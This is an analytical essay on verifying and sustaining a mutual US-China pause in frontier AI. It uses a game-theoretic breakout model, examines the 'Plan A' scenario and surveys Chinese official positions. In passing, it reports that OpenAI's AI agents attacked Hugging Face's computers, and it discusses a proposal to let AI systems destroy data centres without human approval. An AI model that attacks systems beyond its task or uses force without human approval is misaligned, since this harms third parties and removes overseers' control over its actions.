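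Such research would make a later breakout faster. The effective compute of a training run is roughly the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a follower doubled its stock of chips during a one-year pause, as the agreement allowed, and secretly doubled its algorithmic efficiency as well. Inspectors would see only the added chips, but the follower could begin its breakout with four times the effective compute it had when the pause started.

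Even if a small secret laboratory found promising methods, it would struggle to tell which ones would work in a full training run. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations depend on scale. To find out which methods work, the laboratory would need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with restrictions on research. Eight are meant to find or discourage secret projects, 12 apply to organisations already known to do advanced AI work, five monitor what declared chips are used for, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects, and prefers automated checks of code and model use for known organisations.

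One of the more promising mechanisms is to look for new algorithms when someone tries to use them. A secret laboratory might develop a better training method on a few chips but need a large data centre to exploit it. If the large data centres are under inspection, reviewers can examine every training run for unfamiliar methods. This would stop the laboratory from using the method on declared chips but not in a large secret data centre, and Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge.

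Scher also thinks it helps that few people can do this work, probably tens of thousands worldwide. If governments made the research a crime, most of them would presumably move to other work. He informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That may be reasonable for companies and universities, but it is a poor guide to a secret state project, whose staff would be working on their own government's orders.

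The small number of experts will also matter less as AI takes over their work. For now, a secret project needs both compute and skilled people, who might reveal it. Once AI can do the research by itself, the project will need only compute. According to Amodei, AI is already helping to build its successors, so this safeguard against secrecy is weakening. A pause that permitted unlimited use of existing models might therefore allow a good deal of automated research. Inspectors could restrict chips to approved models, but no existing test can prove that a model is incapable of doing AI research.

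Someone would also have to define the forbidden research, which is difficult because a pause is supposed to leave room for safety work, and understanding a model better often helps people improve it. Scher deliberately leaves the definition to others. A vaguer definition would lead honest researchers to break the rules by accident more often and make it easier for a government to explain away a violation. Governments could also use close surveillance of scientists to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

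Scher works at MIRI, which has drafted an agreement to halt superintelligence development, so he has reason to want verification to succeed. Even so, he is uncertain how easy verification would be. On this evidence, once the tools were ready, inspectors could probably prevent a follower from using its known data centres for a large training run, but they could not be confident of preventing it from improving its algorithms.

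### The security cost of transparency

A government might refuse inspections even if it intended to keep the agreement, for reasons given by Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada. An inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centres support military or intelligence work. The inspector might also discover how a leading company organises its research. Monitoring devices could be designed to spy on or sabotage the machines they were attached to.

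Even limited reports could reveal a good deal when combined. An analyst who compared chip use with satellite images, hiring and purchases might work out when a company planned to finish its next model. Better AI would make such analysis easier, and a rival could store today's reports and study them again later.

Daley thinks these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying will release less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, because it would also be better for espionage.

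The main technical reply is that inspectors do not have to see the secrets. In a scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the developer's data centre produces a short code for each piece of data it uses. The code does not reveal the data but lets someone check later that nobody has changed the data. The developer then sends the data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. Programs there check that the data match the codes and that the training followed the rules, and only the result of these checks leaves the building.

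Parts of this already exist, though nobody has yet built the neutral data centre. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined that used chip security features to test AI confidentially. But those partners were cooperating. Testing between rival states would be much harder, because each has skilled hackers and a strong reason to steal the other's models.

Daley proposes that the inspected country should be able to check exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, which he calls "filterability". Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he admits that doing the same for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state is still conjecture. Harack and colleagues suggest a much simpler precaution, advising governments not to put AI data centres beside secret military equipment, so that inspectors would have fewer secrets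 to see.

Some critics, including the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, think the whole approach is mistaken. The institute argues that arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. Counting chips would indeed not show whether a country was keeping to a pause, because hospitals and armies use the same chips. Researchers are therefore trying to check what the chips are doing. Until those checks are ready, this is a strong objection to any pause that leaves the data centres running.

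No verification system would remove all doubt, so governments would have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number had a scientific basis. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification was impossible. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear arms control that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. He also urges experts to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely.

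Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. AI is changing too fast for its verification methods to take that long. In November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers made a start with *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the two countries might develop methods that both could trust. They write that finding practical arrangements will take more research and testing, and the involvement of governments and companies.

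## How long could a mutual AI pause hold?

Even if inspections worked well enough for Washington and Beijing to agree on a pause, and both kept to it, the agreement could weaken over time. The gap between their best models would stay the same, but both countries would keep adding chips. The more compute a country had, the faster it could train a more advanced model if it quit the pause, and the less time its rival would have to respond.

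### Why the response window shrinks

Gan applied the catch-up model to a follower that secretly keeps developing AI during a mutual pause. The follower again starts six months behind, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A year into the pause, each country would have four times its initial compute and could do research twice as fast as at the start. After two years, each would have 16 times its initial compute and could do research four times as fast.

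A follower that began cheating later in the pause would start from the same model as on the first day but would reach the leader's frozen model sooner. Catching up would take 12 months if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. The catch-up time falls more slowly than research speeds up because part of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, which extra chips do not accelerate. Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see the same six-month gap throughout.

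An inspection standard that was good enough at the start of a pause would later become too weak. If inspectors needed ten months to discover secret training that began on the first day, the leader could still restart in time. If the training began a year later and took just as long to discover, the follower would overtake the leader more than a month before inspectors found it.

### The four outcomes

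The governments must also want to keep the agreement. Gan treats the pause as a game in which each government either pauses or secretly advances. Each one's payoff depends on both choices:

| This country | Its rival | Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | Cooperation (C) | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses | Successful breakout (T) | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | Race (R) | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | Left behind (S) | 0.6 |

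In arbitrary units, surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control over advanced AI is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would wipe out the value of both survival and control. Its probability is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do.

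Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout yields 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring can change the result. If the rival detects cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the country that cheated gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2.

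### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Let m stand for the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month that it would produce while a country was cheating. Let w be the response window in months. If findings come at random, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is the base of natural logarithms. Cheating pays R with that probability and T otherwise. A country has no reason to cheat if C is at least as large as the average of these two payoffs, which requires

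m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

The quantity ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. In this example, a country would gain 2.2 over a race by breaking out successfully and 1.5 by cooperating, so ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month.

Such light monitoring would take 31 months on average to expose a cheat, with only a 32 percent chance of doing so within the 12-month window. It is just enough to deter cheating because getting caught reduces the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. A 68 percent chance of 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of 1.0 give an average payoff of 2.5, the same as cooperating.

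A cautious government would probably want more monitoring. If its rival cheated anyway, through miscalculation or recklessness, the breakout would succeed about two times in three. Reducing that to one time in ten would take six times as much monitoring, and in this example neither country would pay for it.

### When the agreement fails

Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each unit of m. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so the most it would pay for is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Even that would leave a breakout on the first day with about an even chance of success. Monitoring at this level can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. As the window shrinks, the agreement gets closer to this limit:

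| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring would still be technically possible, but each country would do better to race than to pay for it.

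A 19-month pause would be too short to gain all the safety benefits in the model. The modelled probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A mutual pause with continued safety research cuts this to 27 percent if it lasts 12 months, 7 percent if 24 and 2.3 percent if 36. These figures assume that the first country to develop AI better than human scientists in every field somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the probability of catastrophe is still 79 percent with a 24-month pause.

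### What moves the date

Changing one assumption at a time can lengthen the agreement by a year or prevent it from starting:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
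| Copying supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress, not 81 percent | 8.0 |
| Copying supplies 41 percent | 2.5 |
| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The cost of monitoring matters a great deal. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about one proposed agreement, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. It would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The model leaves out the harm to a country when inspectors learn its secrets, which governments may care about more than the money.

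Compute growth is probably slower than the example assumes. AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year, doubling about every ten months. The leading company's compute would double faster, about every seven months, because its share was also rising. In the example, the agreement fails once compute has grown roughly ninefold. If each country's compute doubled only every ten months, the agreement could last well over two years.

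The similarity of the two rivals, by contrast, shortens the time the agreement could hold. The example assumes that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, which is probably too high. If a Chinese laboratory's own research runs at about half the American speed, as Parrack's figures for Forethought imply, the window starts at around seven months. That is barely more than the 6.9 months the agreement needs, so the agreement would fail almost as soon as it began. With a ratio based on national compute, it would last between two and a half and eight months.

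A bigger lead would help an agreement start. Gan calculates that if the follower copies nothing, the leader must be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter as much. A country with a large lead in chips therefore needs a smaller lead in models.

If two countries had equally good models, whichever one cheated on a pause would immediately be ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough. An agreement between them is therefore possible only if a lead has to be long to be decisive.

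The leader may cheat too. The example assumes the follower would always have 12 months to respond, but the leader's compute also grows during a pause. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and cooperation fails at month 12.4.

How long the agreement lasts also depends on how both governments expect a race to end. If they thought the leader would end up with 55 percent of strategic control instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from a breakout, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

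### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so month 18.9 is an illustration rather than a forecast. The shrinking window is a firmer result because it depends only on compute growing while the models stay frozen. The date barely depends on how fast AI develops once it can automate its own engineering. Doubling the length of that period from 18 to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1.

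The follower might also gain nothing from winning the sprint. As in a one-sided pause, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would lose its lead but still be the first to reach AI better than human scientists, at month 39.6. The breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's computer systems. If only the final result matters, the follower has no reason to break out and the agreement could last longer. But the leader's recovery depends on the same doubtful assumption that the follower's research is slow.

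The threat to restart may also not be credible. In the game, a race has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a government that catches its rival cheating gets a higher payoff from racing (1.0) than from staying paused (0.6). But in the scenario on which the model is based, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80 percent. At that level, recovering half of strategic control is worth only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, while restarting brings an extra loss of 0.6. The cheated government would rather stay paused, so its rival has no reason to fear being caught.

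Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the window is too short again. With those risks, cooperation can hold for only about four months, and something else would have to keep the agreement together until month 6.1.

Reducing the risk of catastrophe from full-speed development from 75 percent to 25 percent would not solve the problem. The threat to restart would be credible from the beginning, but avoiding a race would be worth less. At the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation would fail after month 0.1, and at half that cost, it would fail after month 5.3. A pause can hold only if governments fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would let a cheater win to avoid one.

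The game also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real evidence would often be ambiguous, and a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. But the game also leaves out the value of future cooperation, which would give governments another reason to keep the agreement. Even when cooperation is possible, the two governments may race because each expects the other to.

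### Testing Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposed a much longer pause in Plan A, a detailed scenario published in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI then advances slowly under shared rules until 2035, when the two countries pause development at the level of top human experts until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

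A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but the plan slows the growth of compute. The plan's figures, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, have the world's stock of compute growing by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. Ninefold growth would take nearly five years at the middle of that range and a little over three at the top. If the response window were still 12 months in 2035, the pause might therefore last for most or all of its planned length.

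Plan A would also leave a secret project with far fewer chips than in the game, where a cheat can use its whole growing stock of compute. Under the plan, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blogger contributed some of the plan's text and so is not a neutral judge. The planners say in *Additional research for Plan A* that they disagreed about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

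The greater danger is that a government would suddenly start using its declared data centres for forbidden purposes. Compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the pause could also use powerful published algorithms that regulators had banned.

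If the response window shrank in the same proportion, the formula m ≥ ξ/w would require about 25 times as much monitoring in 2033 as with a 12-month window, and about 600 times as much in 2040. Monitoring would have to be continuous and mostly automatic instead of relying on occasional inspections, and governments would have to respond almost at once.

These estimates may exaggerate the speed. A reader replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research has to wait for results. If an experiment takes a week, adding chips will not produce its first results sooner. Fitting a year of progress into a day would require overcoming nearly every such delay immediately. But even a breakout that took several months would be faster than the one the example allows for at the start.

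Under the plan, the United States would also lose most of the lead that gave it time to respond. Its share of the world's compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent, and all AI research would be public.

### Can the threat of destruction replace time?

The plan proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address the danger from accumulated compute, which AI Futures Project and its critics both call "dry tinder". Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded permission from the other country. A government that detected a breakout could then destroy the other country's compute instead of trying to catch up.

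Forethought doubts that governments could detect a breakout and respond quickly enough, and doubts even more that they would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China struck its data centres, the United States would strike back, and both would lose enormously valuable equipment. China might still lose the race, because the United States could copy its improved models somewhere safe before the strike.

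Mutual destruction would also leave China with about a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from a little over half before. Each country would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to its share before the deal. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their automated industry.

One suggested remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of both countries' economies. It would also give AI control over military force during a pause meant to keep AI under control. Monitoring that gave people enough time to decide would be much safer, but it requires limiting how much compute accumulates.

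### Terms that would lengthen the window

The most direct remedy is to limit new chips. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the ninefold growth that ends cooperation in the example would take a little over three years instead of 19 months. Stopping compute growth altogether would remove this cause of the shrinking window.

Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new data centres and chip factories, and improving AI slowly through better software. A persuasive reason to limit hardware early is that governments could easily allow more chips later if this approach didn't work. If they instead built huge data centres first and then found that they couldn't monitor them, they would have to destroy valuable equipment.

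Slow hardware growth has drawbacks, however. Better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Slow hardware growth may also push developers towards compact models whose reasoning people cannot read, when larger models with readable reasoning would probably be safer.

A limit on chips would also not stop research on algorithms, and that research would make a later breakout faster. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such work much. Parties to an agreement who counted only chips would therefore overestimate how long they had to respond to a breakout.

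Review dates could protect a country that failed to notice cheating. A breakout succeeds only if the follower catches up before the leader restarts, and the leader restarts at the end of the pause even if it has found no cheating. If the pause lasts six months, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up would not do so before the leader restarts. In the example, six-month terms would give this protection until about month 23, when catch-up time falls below six months.

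Automatic renewal would undo the benefit of a six-month limit, because a follower that cheated from the first day would catch up at month 12, just as the second term ended. Each renewal should therefore depend on a fresh inspection, with stricter requirements as less time remains before a cheater could catch up. If the pause lapsed unless both sides renewed it, a suspicious government could leave without having to prove that its rival had cheated.

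Fixed terms are also risky because governments may fall out over something else before the next review. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and which expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore proposes using the time to make AI safe within a decade or two, rather than relying on the agreement to last forever.

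Shared safety research would make cooperation more valuable, giving the follower less reason to break out, though it could still do so just as fast. In Gan's example, requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader cuts the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. The value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so the agreement needs a window of only 5.4 months and lasts until month 25.5. Checking the research would add to monitoring costs, but if they rose by less than about 27 percent, the agreement would still last longer than it would without the requirement.

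Both countries would also need to stay ready to restart. The United States took nearly eight months to return to atmospheric nuclear testing after August 1961, which was fast enough because experts expected the Soviet Union to need years to pull ahead. In the AI example, an eight-month delay would use up two-thirds of the window on the first day, and any delay longer than about five months would rule out cooperation from the beginning.

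A paused AI company should be able to restart faster than the Pacific test organisation, which had lost its task force and much of its site. The company would still be using its chips to serve customers, and its engineers could be doing safety research. But part of the delay in 1961 and 1962 came from Kennedy's reluctance to test, and keeping equipment ready, as Safeguard C later required, would not have shortened that part. An AI agreement could reduce this kind of delay by settling in advance what evidence would allow a country to restart and who in each government could give the order.

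## Would China match American restraint?

China would have to be willing to sign an agreement on any of these terms. By early December 2026, Beijing had neither offered nor refused to slow its AI development, while Trump had rejected a slowdown for the United States. The evidence on Chinese intentions consists of a few official statements, two modest agreements with Washington, and much commentary in state media.

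### What Beijing has said officially

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to pace frontier AI development. When reporters asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy, though the essay had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

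Guo was milder the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that the speed of AI progress makes it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find an effective solution alone. He also pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, which updates a list of risks and recommends precautions. As he described it, the framework does not limit how capable a model may be.

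On 8 December a reporter asked Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Mao did not say yes or no, but answered that governments should promptly improve measures against loss of control and discuss AI safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums. Zhang (2026) reports the exchange in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* ("Does China agree to a coordinated slowdown of AI development?").

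Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, wrote in September that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. That was true of Trump, who had posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The evidence for Xi's position was Guo's remark about fear-mongering, which was hostile to the American executives but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

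China's preference for the United Nations may be sincere. In June, Mao had said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (*Xinhua's AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026), and a pause negotiated between Washington and Beijing would involve only major countries. But the preference is also convenient, because talks among nearly 200 governments would take far longer and Chinese companies could keep working in the meantime.

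China's other actions in 2026 give little sign that it wants to slow down. In July, Xi launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose 29 founding members did not include the United States, Britain or the European Union. He also urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, notes that China has nonetheless taken part in safety diplomacy, including by signing the first international declaration on AI safety in 2023. At home, Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release. These reviews do not cover later changes to a model, but they show that Beijing can hold back a company's product.

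### The September summit

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI safety in September after a two-year break. The first session took place as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September.

*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives China's official list of results. The two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese name leaves out superintelligence, and the Chinese list contains nothing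 about slowing down.

The incident channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents attacked Chinese computers the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it. But neither government could learn from the channel whether the other was training a stronger model, and neither has to give up any progress to use it. The Chinese list does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

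On 28 September, Guo said China was willing to continue exchanges through the new dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down joint safety work and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies.

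No American government has offered China mutual restraint, so China has never declined such an offer. Some American companies have slowed or stopped development for a time, but Beijing could not verify that and had no promise that it would last. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that key groups might not take up pacing unless one of the governments called it a priority, or at least a possibility, and neither government did.

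### The slowdown as containment

State-media commentary goes further than the ministries. In the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) presents supporters and opponents of an American slowdown as sharing the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in the article, argues that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicts that no company will actually slow down itself. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead.

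Other Chinese commentators argue more carefully. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, argues that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned before the summit that safety talks could become another means of containment.

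The Global Times chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of how opinion divides inside the Chinese government. But they could understand Amodei correctly and still be suspicious. In his essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He wants China to fall further behind the United States first, and then to slow down with it. An official in Beijing could believe what he writes about the dangers of AI and still conclude that his plan is bad for China.

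American critics distrust China just as much. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements and used its power to stop other countries from enforcing its obligations. If so, the United States should avoid any deal in which it must fulfill its commitments first. Trade disputes are an imperfect guide, though, because a country that evades a trade rule risks tariffs, while one that breaks an AI pause might restart a race it was losing.

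### What a follower wants

China's choice depends on whether the United States would slow down regardless of what China does. If it would, a Chinese government that cared only about relative position would keep developing frontier AI, since it would have no reason to offer anything in return for restraint it was already getting.

One argument that China would match American restraint is that it shares the danger. Mark Beall, an American who met Communist Party advisers and the heads of Chinese AI laboratories before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, argues in a Townhall column that a dangerous AI from a Chinese company threatens Beijing just as an American one threatens Washington. He writes that many officials he met understood this. Beall was arguing for a deal, and the officials may have told him what he hoped to hear. But the Chinese government already reviews what chatbots may say, so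 it seems unlikely to be indifferent to AI that nobody could control.

A follower might also want a freeze because it is losing. If AI now speeds up AI research, the country with better models and far more compute may pull away, and a mutual pause would prevent that. This argument applies to China only if its government thinks it is losing. Chinese state media say the gap is closing, and a government that believed them would see little reason to stop just before catching up.

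Even if China fears advanced AI, it may refuse a pause that would keep it behind for good. If both countries stopped at the same time, the United States would still have the better model. American companies could keep selling it, and the government could keep using it, for as long as the pause lasted. China might accept second place for a year to make AI safer. Accepting it for a decade would be much harder, and harder still if the United States kept restricting chip exports to China.

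The Soviet Union was similarly behind in warhead design in 1958, yet it accepted a moratorium on nuclear testing, which would save money and hold back American designers too. It left almost three years later, when its scientists had new designs to test and the Berlin crisis made a show of force attractive. China could accept an AI pause and later leave it for much the same reasons. But being behind was easier for the Soviet Union to accept, because the moratorium let it build as many bombs of proven design as it wanted, and enough of them would deter an attack even if American warheads were better. Nobody knows whether a weaker AI could protect a country from a stronger one in the same way. The Soviet government had also campaigned for a test ban for years, whereas the Chinese government has never proposed an AI slowdown.

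The Soviet example may not appeal to Beijing. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how long the superpowers had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal that trades throttling for pacing.

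The reasoning behind such a threat runs as follows:

1. The United States wants to slow down, but fears that China would catch up if it did so alone.
2. China would rather keep going than accept a freeze that holds it in second place.
3. The United States threatens to throttle China if it refuses. The threat could cover chips and access to American models, or ordinary trade as well.
4. Refusal now costs China more than it did. If it costs enough, a mutual slowdown becomes the better choice.
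5. China agrees, and the United States does not carry out the threat.

Gan's game gives a rough idea of how large the threat would have to be. There, both countries share strategic control equally during a pause, and each gets a payoff of 2.5. If a freeze left China with a smaller share, *s*, its payoff would be 0.9 × (1 + 4s) − 0.2. The threat must at least make up the difference between this and what China would get by refusing:

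| China's share of control under the freeze | Payoff from accepting | Threat needed if the US would pause anyway | Threat needed if the US would race | The same, if China thinks a race is only as risky as a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.7 | None | None |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | None | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.1 | None | 0.8 |

In these units, a country's survival is worth 1. Refusing to pause is worth 3.2 to China if the United States pauses anyway. If both countries race, refusing is worth 1.0 with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and 1.9 if China puts that chance at 10 percent. The last two figures assume that China expects an equal share of control from a race. If it expected less, it would accept a worse deal.

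Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, an American promise to pause whatever China does would weaken the American negotiating position more than anything else. If Beijing feared the race and the United States offered to slow down only if China did too, the United States might need no economic threat. Persuading Chinese officials that the danger is real could therefore partly replace a trade threat, and offering China better terms would too.

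The threat of throttling could also help sustain the agreement. In the game, if throttling cut the payoff of a country caught cheating from 1.0 to 0.5, the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from about 32 percent to about 26 percent.

### Objections to the threat

The most obvious objection is that China can retaliate. In autumn 2025, American farmers missed billions of dollars of soybean sales to China because trade talks had stalled, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* noted. China also dominates the supply of several minerals that American manufacturers need. Restrictions severe enough to put effective pressure on China would hurt the United States as well. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Throttling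 could stop far short of a sharp break, but Beijing would have less reason to give in to milder restrictions.

Thorbecke wants AI safety talks kept apart from trade and the rest of the economic contest, so that neither side treats a danger to everyone as a bargaining chip. But the governments held their first session inside the trade talks. This put AI in front of officials with the power to make deals, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks.

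Coercion might also get China to sign an agreement without cooperating. A government that signed under pressure would resent the inspectors and look for a way out, and the pressure would seem to confirm commentators' claims that the slowdown was a form of containment. China would gain as much from a successful secret breakout whether it had signed willingly or under pressure. A threat helps prevent cheating only if inspectors would catch the cheating and the United States would then carry out the threat.

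The most immediate obstacle is that an American president who turns down joint safety work is unlikely to risk a trade war to get it. At the September summit, Trump and Xi endorsed mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, so American policy was moving away from the pressure the plan needs.

### Do chip controls help or hurt?

The United States already restricts China's access to chips, and supporters of a deal could propose easing those controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. The United States had this leverage at the first American–Chinese AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, because it had imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, but it was not offering to trade it for Chinese restraint. Beall's explanation that the talks "produced nothing because there was no leverage" is therefore doubtful.

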